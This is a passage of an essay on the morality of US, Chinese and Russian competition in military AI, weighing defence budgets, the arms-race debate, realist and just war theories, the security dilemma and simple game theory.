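# Is great-power competition in military AI morally justified?

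## What does it mean to justify a race in military AI?

Great-power competition in military AI is the effort by the United States, China and Russia to adopt artificial intelligence in their armed forces sooner or more effectively than their rivals. Military AI is software that learns from data or reasons, and that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, cyber operations or weapons. Governments defend this competition on moral as well as strategic grounds. They argue that it helps their nations survive and protects their citizens, and that a victory by the worse side would cause harm. They also hope that smarter weapons will kill fewer people. Religious and secular critics think these arguments are too weak to justify everything governments use them to defend.

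At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several models of drone that can fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. Xi Jinping watched with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian reported in *US, China race to build AI weapons* (New York Times, April 2026) that Pentagon officials then concluded that the American programme for unmanned combat drones lagged behind China's, and pressed domestic companies to do more. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, the Californian defence start-up Anduril began making similar-looking self-flying drones at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio. One defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap.

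The Pentagon hurried because a rival with a weapon that the United States lacks might one day use it. Justifying the hurry is harder than explaining it, because a justification has to show that the act was permissible given the risks it put on other people, including people in the rival state. The fear must be well founded and the response proportionate to the threat. Officials in Beijing can also point to the factory in Ohio and give the same reason for building more drones. Each government might then be able to defend its own next step, even though nobody could defend the combined outcome.

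### What the three states are building

Much of military AI is software that advises people. In 2017, for example, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to sort drone footage and satellite images that its analysts had no time to look at. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a longer printing of the New York Times report, describes how Google left the project after its employees protested and how the data company Palantir took it over in 2019. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person steers them remotely, so the spending figures are easy to misread.

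The American figures are at least public. Frenkel and colleagues put the Pentagon's latest request for autonomous systems at more than $13 billion. Later that month the Pentagon released details of a far larger request for the 2027 fiscal year, including $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance". Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) breaks this down into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for contested logistics (keeping forces supplied under attack), and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. Only $4.5 billion is labelled "collaborative autonomy". A further $58.5 billion would go to AI and joint command and control. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, $46 billion of that is for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal".

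By early December 2026 Congress had not approved the request. The Pentagon had asked for mandatory funds for drones and AI, outside the annual spending bills (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems was part of a $350 billion package, which the administration hopes to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. Military Times warns that the $50 billion may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion. By then the House had passed a resolution allowing $60 billion in all, largely to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). In December Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described the package as apparently at a dead end.

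Deliveries are a better guide than promises to what exists. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* lists 2026 deliveries to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East: more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and some 24,000 counter-drone systems, for about $782 million. These figures cover only one command, and the Army separately plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. Still, 1,300 is far below the "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems that Hegseth promised for this year, with millions to follow. He also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support it.

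China and Russia keep their military AI budgets secret, though some researchers think China spends about as much as the United States. Two American officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China is developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input, and that Russia is building Lancet drones that circle in the sky and pick their own targets. In 2014, Russian planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of their combat power autonomous by 2025, but a robotic armed vehicle they tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets.

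Most of the claims about current Chinese and Russian work thus come from unnamed officials of a rival government that is asking for money to catch up. The claims may well be right, since China did fly the drones on camera and the war in Ukraine has given Russia strong reasons to automate. But nobody outside these governments can say with confidence who is ahead, so a moral argument that starts from "we are behind" is open to the same doubt.

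### The ideas in the dispute

Realism is a family of theories that explain and judge the conduct of states in terms of power and survival, in a world without a common government. A state under attack has no police to call, so realists expect it to arm, and many of them think a responsible leader ought to arm it. Offensive realists hold that states are safest with as much power as they can get, while defensive realists think states are safer with enough power to be secure without alarming others.

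Just war theory sets moral conditions for going to war and for fighting it. Under the first set, *jus ad bellum*, a state may go to war only for a just cause, above all defence against attack. A legitimate authority must make the decision, with the right intention and as a last resort. The war must also have a reasonable prospect of success and be proportionate, meaning that the good it can achieve outweighs the harm. The second set, *jus in bello*, requires soldiers to aim only at military targets (the rule of discrimination) and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Because theorists drew up both sets for war itself, some philosophers propose a further set, *jus ante bellum*, for designing and buying weapons in peacetime.

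Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening defeat or retaliation. It has moral appeal because a weapon can deter an attack without being fired. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said deterrence is why all three powers are building AI weapons, and he borrowed the Cold War phrase "mutually assured destruction".

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to arm. China and the United States may be in one, if each built its drones out of fear. A security dilemma can become an arms race, in which rival states each arm faster because the other does. An arms race can also start because one rival wants conquest, in which case the other's fear is justified.

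### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre thinks there is no AI arms race. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He already held this view in CNAS's *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021), and he explained his reasons in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

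Scharre argues that scholars reserve the term "arms race" for above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries, as with battleships before the First World War or nuclear weapons after the Second. The Pentagon could not say how much of its budget goes to AI, but Bloomberg journalists who went through the budget put the figure at about 1 per cent. Generals may call AI their top priority, Scharre said, but judging by their spending, it is the F-35 fighter. He sees a competition in adoption, because American and Chinese forces will have access to roughly the same technology, with perhaps six to twelve months between the two countries' leading laboratories. If the US military is five or ten years behind those laboratories in using AI, a one-year lead at the frontier gives it no advantage over a military that has learned to use the technology well.

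The 1 per cent figure is the weakest part of this case. It was already old when Scharre cited it, and it depends heavily on what one counts. The market-research firm Deltek searched the 2025 request by keyword and, in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, counted $20.9 billion for AI-related programmes. That would be more than 1 per cent even of the record request for 2027. But Deltek's total had hardly changed from the year before and was $2.4 billion below the 2023 level, so whatever the right share was, the count doesn't suggest that the country was racing.

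AI's share of the defense budget looks larger in the 2027 request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the whole request at $1,450 billion. (The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense.) The $58.5 billion for AI and command networks is 4 per cent of that. Without the $46 billion "arsenal", the share falls to 0.9 per cent, very close to Scharre's original figure. The apparent jump in AI spending therefore depends on one item that Congress has not approved. The comparison is also rough, because the $58.5 billion includes command systems that Bloomberg may not have counted.

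A small share of the budget does not rule out a race either. Scharre's own definition is based on spending above the normal level, and a small item can grow at an abnormal rate. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked to increase funding for its autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, about 240 times as much. Even if Congress funded only a fifth of that, it would be hard to keep calling the spending normal.

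The evidence on whether each side arms because of the other is mixed. The response to the Beijing parade looks like one rival reacting to another. But developing a new aircraft and building a factory for it rarely takes only six months, so the parade probably sped up a programme that was already under way. The Pentagon also has reasons that do not involve China. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027 to maintain military edge* reports that its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, spoke of how drones are changing the battlefield when he defended the drone budget in April. The Pentagon would have learned that from the wars in Ukraine and Iran even without the parade. The public record cannot show whether China in turn arms faster because of American purchases.

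Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, has a different objection to the term. He told the New York Times that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and nobody talks about an electricity arms race. The comparison works well for software that reads satellite images or orders spare parts, but less well for the aircraft in Beijing. Steel and steam turbines were general-purpose technologies too, and Britain and Germany still raced to build battleships with them.

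"Arms race" is therefore a poor description of military AI as a whole, though it may soon be accurate for drones and autonomous weapons. Scharre fears a race that would barely show up in military budgets. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that armed forces could end up in "an arms race in speed", in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines react faster, even if its own commanders would rather not.

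Calling the competition a race has moral consequences. A common defence of the build-up is the necessity argument, the claim that a state must build military AI because a rival will build it anyway. This argument is persuasive largely if the competition is a sprint in which any pause is fatal. If Scharre is right about adoption, a state can take a year to test a system and lose little, and it may lose more by giving its soldiers unreliable software.

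### Four acts that need separate reasons

A government in a military AI race may do four things: develop the technology, field it early, seek superiority over its rivals, and refuse limits that others are ready to accept. People argue about "the race" as though these were one decision, but an argument that justifies developing military AI may not justify the other three.

Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried air and missile defences with an automatic mode. Several missiles may arrive at once from different directions, too fast for a human crew to respond. Once the crew switches the mode on, the system detects the missiles and shoots them down. The argument for developing such a system is among the strongest in this field because it protects people who would otherwise die, its targets are mostly missiles, and a slower method would not work.

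Suppose the navy now wants to install a new version before it has finished testing. Protection is then a reason to wait as well as a reason to hurry, because an unreliable defence endangers the people around it. In 2003 the Patriot, a land-based system of the same family, was involved in a couple of friendly-fire incidents. Scharre worries that China's armed forces might accept a high failure rate because they feel behind, or because Xi has given an order. This is conjecture, and he adds that the Chinese officers he talks to are wary of AI and want humans to supervise it. There is pressure to hurry in Washington too. Hegseth, who in January told every branch of the forces to "accelerate like hell", asked an audience in October which rules he could sign away. Some of those rules may be mere paperwork, but a government that wants to drop one has to show that doing so would not let a fault go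 undetected.

Seeking superiority needs a different justification. To save its crew, the ship has to stop the missiles an enemy can fire at it, but its defences need not be better than those of the enemy's ships. Both navies can be safe from missiles in this sense, but they cannot both be superior. President Trump sought superiority in December 2026 when he urged Congress to pass the whole defence budget and promised that "nobody will be even close to competing with us". To defend that aim, he would have to show why the United States in particular should be superior, or why only superiority would keep it safe. He would also have trouble saying when the aim had been met because, as Scharre points out, rivals can count each other's ships and aircraft but cannot tell whose swarming software is better without a fight.

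The case for the ship's defences gives no reason to reject most limits on military AI. In 2024, for example, the United States and China made a non-binding pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The pledge does not affect missile defence on ships, and both countries have continued to build military AI since. But a ban on every weapon that fires without a human command would remove the defences' automatic mode. The danger to the crew would justify asking for an exception for missile defence, but a government that rejected the whole ban would need a further argument, such as that its rival would sign and then cheat.

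## Do moral rules bind states that compete for power?

A government that rejects a ban because its rival would cheat is offering a justification, which suggests it thinks it owes one. Some realists deny that states owe any moral justification, because they think morality doesn't apply between states. Others think leaders have a separate morality, which puts their people's safety first and judges acts by their results. More recent realists claim only to explain what states do. An official who calls a military AI programme "realistic" could have any of these views in mind, and they permit very different programmes.

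### No justice without equals or a common ruler

In 416 BC, during a long war with Sparta, Athens and its allies sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. Before the attack, Athenian envoys met the island's leaders in private and told them to leave justice out of the discussion. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, has the envoys say that justice matters only when the two sides are equally strong, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

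The envoys argued that Athens could not let a weak island defy it, because its subjects would take this as a sign of fear and rebel. They also claimed that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, by a law of their nature, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the power. If that were true, blaming Athens would be as pointless as blaming the tide. The Melians refused to submit, but surrendered after a siege. The Athenians then killed all the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled 500 colonists on the island.

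Thucydides does not say that he agrees with the envoys, and he gives the Melians some good answers. They warned that every remaining neutral would now expect to be next and would turn against Athens. They also asked the Athenians not to destroy a "common protection", the chance for people in danger to appeal to what is fair, because Athens might need it one day. Twelve years later it did. Xenophon, who continued the history, reports that when Athens had lost the war its citizens lay awake fearing the fate of the Melians. Corinth and Thebes wanted the city destroyed. Sparta refused, and cited what Athens had done for Greece against the Persians, a service that the envoys at Melos had declined even to mention as a claim of right. (Sparta may also have wanted a counterweight to Thebes.)

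In the seventeenth century, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes supplied a theory for the envoys' position. He argued in *Leviathan* that people with no common ruler fight for gain, safety and reputation. Even a peaceful person has reason to strike first, because he cannot know who is planning to attack him. Hobbes doubted that all humanity had ever lived like this, but he thought that kings always had. He compared them to gladiators because they kept forts on their frontiers and guns pointed at each other. He wrote that there is no law without a common power, and no injustice without law. By this reasoning, nothing the United States and China do to each other can be unjust, since nobody governs them both.

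Hobbes still thought sovereigns were bound by the rules that reason gives to anyone who wants peace, which he sets out two chapters later in *Of Other Laws of Nature*. In conscience these rules always bind everyone, so a ruler must sincerely want them to take effect. He need not follow them when others don't, because a man who kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But a man who is sufficiently assured that others will follow the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war. Hobbes therefore excuses a state that arms because it cannot trust its rival, but not one that turns down an agreement it could safely keep.

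### A morality for people in charge

In *Politics as Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich just after Germany's defeat, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) described two ways to act morally. Under the "ethic of ultimate ends", a person does what is right and leaves the results to God, as a pacifist does when he throws away his rifle. Under the "ethic of responsibility", a person has to answer for the foreseeable results of what he does, so a politician who refuses to resist evil by force is responsible if evil wins. The politician also has to plan for people's ordinary failings and has no right to assume that they are good.

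Under Weber's ethic of responsibility, the results of using force can count against it as easily as for it. During the First World War, some revolutionary socialists said they would prefer several more years of war followed by a revolution to an immediate peace without one. Weber expected such a revolution to produce only another bourgeois economy without its feudal remnants, and he thought that even a convinced socialist might reject a goal that required more years of war. He scorned the "power politician" who wants power for its own sake. He also admitted that no ethical theory can determine when a good end justifies a dangerous means, so leaders who follow the ethic of responsibility must consider the consequences of their actions but decide for themselves how to weigh them.

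Hans Morgenthau, a German-born scholar whose textbook trained generations of American students, applied a similar idea to foreign policy. In *A Realist Theory of International Politics*, he argued that an individual may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but a state may not say so on behalf of the people in its care. He held that the supreme virtue in politics is prudence, which he defined as weighing the consequences of the alternatives, and that good motives are no substitute for it. Neville Chamberlain wanted peace and happiness for everyone concerned, but his policy of appeasement helped to make the Second World War inevitable. Winston Churchill was more concerned with personal and national power, yet Morgenthau judged his policies morally better.

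Morgenthau thought that states were still bound by morality. He wrote that states, like individuals, must judge political action by universal principles such as liberty, and that someone who was only a "political man" would be a beast. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that critics misread Morgenthau when they conclude from his emphasis on power that he believed might makes right, and that others have misread Thucydides in much the same way.

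The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was gloomier about what states can achieve. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he argued that groups are worse than individuals at checking their impulses and seeing what outsiders need. He thought patriotism makes this worse, because citizens' willingness to sacrifice themselves for their country serves its selfish aims. He concluded that appeals to conscience will rarely persuade nations to give up an advantage, and that others need power to restrain them.

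Yet Niebuhr still judged nations, including his own. In *The Conflict between Nations and Nations and between Nations and God*, an essay from the start of the Cold War (reprinted in the magazine Providence in 2021), he held that Americans were right to distinguish their freedom from Soviet tyranny. He added that every nation is also in conflict with God, and that believers who understand this should bring some pity and mercy to their country's arrogance. Little (1993), in an article on Niebuhr's thought, warns that when statesmen use moral language without self-criticism, it draws attention away from their real motives. For example, a president who calls a lead in drones a defence of freedom may well believe it, but the drones also bring contracts and prestige.

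### Explaining without permitting

Kenneth Waltz wanted a theory of how states behave that left out moral judgements. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he compared states to firms in a market. Firms that ignore their competitors tend to fail, and the survivors come to resemble each other, although nobody planned it. Similarly, states that neglect their own defence put themselves in danger, and other states learn from their misfortune. Waltz used this to explain why very different governments behave alike. His explanation of why states arm doesn't show that they are morally permitted to, just as explaining why competition leads factories to dump waste in a river doesn't justify the dumping.

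John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, developed a stricter version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, great powers can all hurt each other, no state can be sure what another intends, each wants above all to survive, and each thinks rationally about how to do so. He concludes that great powers will fear one another and take whatever power they can get without unacceptable losses. In his account, this is tragic because even peaceful states cannot escape the security dilemma.

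Mearsheimer's theory explains how states behave, but he also says that they *should* behave this way, because it is the best way to survive in a dangerous world. This "should" resembles a doctor's advice to a patient who wants to live longer. The advice may be sound, but it does not settle what a state may do to others in order to survive.

### From "states compete" to "states may compete"

In a speech or an interview the step from explanation to permission can pass in half a sentence. Written out, it looks like this:

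1. No government stands above states to protect them from one another.
2. States in that condition compete for power.
3. A state that does not compete will not survive.
4. A state may do whatever it must in order to survive.
5. Therefore a state may compete for power.

The first three premises are factual claims that historians could test. Only premise 4, which contains the word "may", is a moral claim. The conclusion does not follow without it, because facts about what happens cannot establish on their own what anyone is allowed to do.

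The argument is just as valid without premise 2, that states do compete. The premise only makes competition seem acceptable, because an act that everybody commits looks normal. But ancient states commonly enslaved the people they conquered, as Athens did at Melos, and being common did not justify the practice. The behaviour of other states matters morally only through the danger it creates, which premise 3 already covers.

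Premise 3 is also stronger than anything Waltz or Mearsheimer claims. They think that a state which fails to compete is more likely to perish, not that it is certain to. If we weaken premise 3 to match their view, we have to strengthen premise 4 so that it permits a state to do whatever lowers the risk to its survival. Few people would accept that. Almost anything might lower the risk a little, including an attack on a harmless neighbour, and the Athenian envoys at Melos argued that conquering the island would make Athens more secure. A defender of the argument must therefore either keep premise 3 as it is, though it is rarely true, or accept a moral premise that would have excused the massacre.

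Realists also disagree about why premise 4 should hold. The Athenian envoys would say that no rules exist between states. Morgenthau would appeal to a government's duty to the people in its care. Waltz would not assert the premise, because he only wanted to explain international politics.

### The case against the realists

Michael Walzer begins *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the book that revived just war theory for modern readers, by attacking the Athenian envoys' claim that the conquest of Melos was necessary. Walzer points out that "necessary" has two meanings. It can mean that the conquest was indispensable for keeping the empire. Other Athenians could have disputed that judgement, and it assumes that the empire was worth keeping at such a cost. It can also mean that the conquest was inevitable, but it looks inevitable only in hindsight, because the Athenians had to debate and decide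 beforehand. They were capable of choosing differently. Eleven years earlier, they had voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, but they changed their minds the next day and sent a second ship to overtake the one carrying the order.

Walzer also defends moral language against Hobbes, who thought people call the same act just or cruel according to their interests. Walzer answers that leaders would not bother to lie in moral terms if the terms meant nothing. A ruler who invades his neighbour claims he was provoked, and the lie is useful only because his listeners agree that an unprovoked invasion is wrong. Governments likewise describe their own weapons as defensive, which gives critics a standard to hold them to.

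In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz challenged Hobbes's comparison between states and persons. Hobbes's lawless world is dreadful because its inhabitants are nearly equal, so that even the weakest can kill the strongest, because they do not depend on each other, and because they cannot expect anyone to keep an agreement without a ruler to enforce it. Beitz argued that states fit this description badly. Their power is very unequal, they trade and form alliances, they share the world with companies and international bodies, and they often keep their agreements without a world police force. Hobbes himself saw part of the difference, remarking that the hostility between kings does not bring the misery of a lawless life because kings protect their subjects' industry.

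These differences are smaller for the powers that are competing in AI. The United States, Russia and China can each devastate the others with nuclear weapons, much as Hobbes's weak man can kill the strongest by stealth. Agreements on military AI are also harder to trust, because software is easy to hide and, as Scharre noted of swarms, rivals cannot judge it by looking. A realist could accept Beitz's argument for most of world politics but still reject it for AI competition among these powers.

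Beitz has another objection that does not depend on such facts. A person's right to defend herself is basic because her life matters for its own sake, whereas a state matters because of the people who live in it. So a state's "survival" has to be understood in terms of what happens to those people. If a government loses influence, or even falls, while its people keep their lives and liberties, that is not the kind of loss that made premise 4 attractive. And if states matter because people do, the people of the rival state count as well.

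Morgenthau appeals to a government's duty to the people in its care and calls national survival a "moral principle", so he already accepts that moral rules apply to states. The dispute is over what those rules require, and duties to particular people have limits everywhere else in life. A father who fears burglars may fit locks and an alarm, but he may not rig a shotgun to fire at whoever opens the garden gate, because the postman opens it too. His duty to his children explains why he spends his money on their safety rather than a stranger's, but it doesn't remove the postman's claim not to be shot.

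A government's duty to its citizens supports China's building drones as much as America's. Morgenthau would have agreed, since he wanted us to judge other nations as we judge our own. American officials who rely on his argument therefore cannot consistently call China's build-up wrong in itself. To condemn it, they would have to point to something else, such as a plan to attack Taiwan.

### What realists say in return

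Realists reply that leaders who set out to do justice in the world have often done more harm than leaders who pursued their states' interests. Morgenthau cites the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. Britain and France correctly judged the attack illegal, had the Soviet Union expelled from the League of Nations, and were ready to send troops to help the Finns. Only Sweden's refusal to let the troops through kept them out of a war with the Soviet Union and Germany at the same time. Morgenthau blamed the Vietnam War on a related mistake. American leaders had treated communism as a single evil to oppose everywhere, and so failed to ask which communist states had the power to threaten the United States.

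Two states that fight over a province can split it or pay for it, but a government that has told its people they are fighting evil will find it hard to compromise. Weber added that a crusader needs followers and keeps them by feeding their hatred and their sense of being in the right. If a president presents competition in military AI as a struggle between freedom and tyranny, his voters could see a treaty that limits both sides equally as a betrayal.

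This is a serious argument for restraint in moral talk, but it doesn't show that states are exempt from morality. When Morgenthau condemned "crusading frenzy" because it destroys nations and civilisations, he was making a moral judgement that a just war theorist could endorse. Leaders can also be cruel without a crusade. The Athenian envoys at Melos said they would not use fine phrases about right, and Athens went on to kill the men of the island.

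Realists can also point to the wars they opposed. The National Interest's *Trump Can Learn From Morgenthau's 6 Principles of Political Realism* treats Morgenthau's criticism of the Vietnam War as evidence that he never rejected ethics in foreign policy. In September 2002, Waltz and Mearsheimer were among 33 scholars who signed an advertisement in the New York Times against invading Iraq. Chivvis (2021), in *The Humility of Restraint*, recommends Niebuhr's criticism of American exceptionalism (the belief that the United States has a special virtue or mission) as a guide for a more disciplined foreign policy.

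The record refutes the idea that realists like war, but it is selective. Many people also count Henry Kissinger as a realist, and he helped to widen the Vietnam War into Cambodia. The grounds for the opposition also matter. The 2002 advertisement had the headline "War with Iraq is not in America's national interest". That kind of objection no longer applies when a war is expected to be cheap and useful, whatever it would do to the people living where it is fought.

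A harder objection to answer is that even if moral rules bind states, each government will interpret them in its own favour, and no court can correct it. Hobbes himself wrote that no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause, but he concluded that people who want peace must accept someone else's judgement. Applied to military AI, his reasoning supports outside inspectors and gives no government a reason to excuse itself from the rules.

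### What a leader could take from each answer

Suppose a president's advisers want a swarm of attack drones that choose their own targets. They expect a rival to have one within two years. Tests of the swarm are unfinished, and the rival has proposed talks on a mutual limit.

The Athenian envoys would let her do anything. She could develop the swarm, field it before the tests are over, ignore the talks and try to dominate her rival. The rival could do the same, and she would have no grounds for complaint if it struck first. Their view also gives her no reason to go ahead, since it permits cancelling the programme as much as approving it. She would still have to consider the Melians' warning and ask how the swarm will affect countries that have not yet taken sides.

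Hobbes would allow a leader who cannot trust her rival to develop military AI. He might even allow her to seek superiority, since he thought that a frightened person may need to master others to be safe. But he also gave a more modest standard, by which a force is sufficient when the enemy can see that the odds do not favour an attack. In arms-control talks, he would require her to sincerely want a limit to work, and to accept one if inspection can give her real security. She also could not insist on keeping a weapon that she would deny to the other side, because one of his laws of nature forbids anyone making peace to reserve a right that they would not grant to the rest.

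Under Weber's and Morgenthau's ethics, she may develop the swarm if the danger is real and the alternatives are worse. Fielding it early is harder to defend, because she must answer for what she can foresee, including faults that the remaining tests might have caught and mistakes by tired operators who trust the machine too much. She must also answer for the rival's foreseeable response, so if her lead would only prompt the rival to catch up, she cannot count it as a lasting gain. And she would need a good reason to refuse even to talk, since talking commits her to little. The weakness of this approach is that it relies entirely on forecasts, and a leader who wants to race can usually find an adviser whose forecast supports racing. Niebuhr would tell her to be most suspicious of any forecast that makes her own country look good.

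Waltz might predict that she will approve the programme, but she would have to add a moral premise before she could cite him to defend it. Mearsheimer would probably advise her to take the lead if she can do so without giving up too much. That is advice about survival, and it is bad advice if the race makes her country less safe.

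## Does national survival require racing?

Whether a race makes a country safer is a question of fact. People who defend racing tend to answer it with the necessity argument, that the other side will build military AI anyway. It takes several more steps to get from that premise to the conclusion that racing makes a country safer.

1. A rival will build military AI whatever we do.
2. If the rival has it and we don't, the rival can defeat or coerce us.
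3. Building it ourselves will make that much less likely.
4. Nothing else, such as an agreement or better defences, would protect us as well.
5. A government may do what the survival of its people requires.
6. Therefore our government may build military AI.

Premise 5 repeats the realists' moral premise, and we can grant it here. The other premises are about rivals, weapons and treaties, and realists have as much reason as pacifists to check them.

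The words "whatever we do" are the most doubtful part of the argument. If China builds drone swarms partly because the United States does, then American purchases help cause the Chinese buildup that officials cite to justify them. The conclusion also justifies only building such weapons. To justify staying ahead, a government needs a stronger version of premise 3, on which the country is safe only if it has more than its rival.

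### How two peaceful states can frighten each other

People who fear burglars can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone else, but states have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening other states. Jervis (1978) used the example of window bars to explain the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany started building one too, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel the British could seize Germany's colonies and trade.

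How bad the problem gets depends partly on whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns cannot be used to invade anyone, so neighbours have little to fear from it unless it frees the owner's army to attack elsewhere. Tanks are harder to classify because they can be used for both. German tanks broke through the Ardennes in 1940, but a well-placed French armoured reserve could have cut them off.

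Whether survival requires racing also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, which Jervis splits into questions of money and timing. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence, it can answer a build-up with a smaller one, the rival can answer with one smaller still, and the race dies down. But if the side that strikes first usually wins, neither can safely wait for clear evidence that the other is arming.

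Charles Glaser, a defensive realist, argued that the answer also depends on what each state knows about the other's motives. In GW Research (2011), his university's magazine, he distinguished states that only want security from "greedy" ones that want to change who controls what. A state whose rival probably wants only security can risk some restraint, because the rival is likely to reciprocate, and reciprocating is evidence that it isn't greedy.

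Glaser thinks racing can be a state's best option when not racing would be even more dangerous. But he judges that three big races reflected flawed policies: Germany's naval challenge to Britain, Japan's to the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with several warheads from the 1970s. Each reduced the security of the state that chose it, and each state had better alternatives. Officials in all three countries presumably believed the build-up was necessary.

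In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) accepts that a build-up can be right even if it provokes a war, provided that the state's situation requires it. Otherwise, the race makes war unnecessarily likely. This is close to the necessity argument, but it puts the burden on the government to show that its situation is dangerous enough to require a build-up.

### Why software may make it worse

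Military AI seems to do badly on both of Jervis's conditions. Anyone with a satellite can see a fort, and engineers can estimate a missile's range. But two drones that look identical may run different software, one to defend a harbour and the other to attack radar stations across the border, and an overnight update could replace the first program with the second. A state that builds only the defensive version has no easy way to prove it.

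Speed seems to favour the attacker. If software can find targets and direct strikes within minutes, the side that moves first might disable the other's radars and command networks before its commanders decide what to do. Commanders who believe this will want machines to handle their response, which is the "arms race in speed" that Scharre fears. They will also be quicker to read an ambiguous signal as an attack.

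AI may not favour the attacker, because fast software also helps shoot down missiles and drones. Governments have misjudged the balance between attack and defence before. As Jervis recounts, Bismarck's quick victories convinced European leaders that the next war would be short and that the attacker would win it. They therefore sought allies early, matched each other's defence budgets and felt strong pressure to strike first in 1914. The war instead brought years of trench fighting in which defence had the advantage. A false belief that AI favours the attacker could do similar damage.

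Discussions of military AI also understate the importance of geography. Glaser argued in GW Research that the Pacific and their nuclear weapons give both China and the United States a large defensive advantage, so each can protect its vital interests as China rises. Relations have worsened since he wrote that, but AI has not reduced the distance between the two countries, and it is hard to see how a swarm of drones could stop missiles from a submarine. Glaser called Taiwan the most volatile point between them. The island lies close to China, and the first few days of a war there might matter a great deal. AI may therefore worsen the security dilemma over Taiwan far more than it endangers the survival of either great power. There may be a good argument for seeking an American lead in drones to defend Taiwan, but it concerns protecting a partner, not American survival.

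### A game with two states

Game theory can help test the claim that a state must race. In a simple game, our state and another each choose whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, taking security, money and the risk of war together. Each box lists our payoff first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
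| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If its rival races, it gets 2 instead of 1 by racing too. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If it describes the world, each state is right to think that it does better by racing, even though both regret the result.

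Now suppose a state that races alone gets only 2.5, with the other numbers unchanged. This might happen because its frightened neighbour soon catches up, or because weapons it rushed into service fail. Racing is still better if the rival races (2 rather than 1), but it is worse if the rival holds back (2.5 rather than 3). The right choice now depends on how likely the rival is to hold back.

If *p* is the chance that the rival will show restraint, then restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is worth more when 1.5*p* > 1, which means the chance that the rival restrains is greater than two thirds.

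Game theorists call this version the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all keep to their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter may still chase the rabbit if he doubts the others. Jervis points out that voicing these doubts gives the others reason to doubt him.

Some governments have failed to consider every possible outcome before concluding that they had to build. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the railways would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted its money but be no less safe. The author therefore favoured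 building but, as Jervis noticed, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

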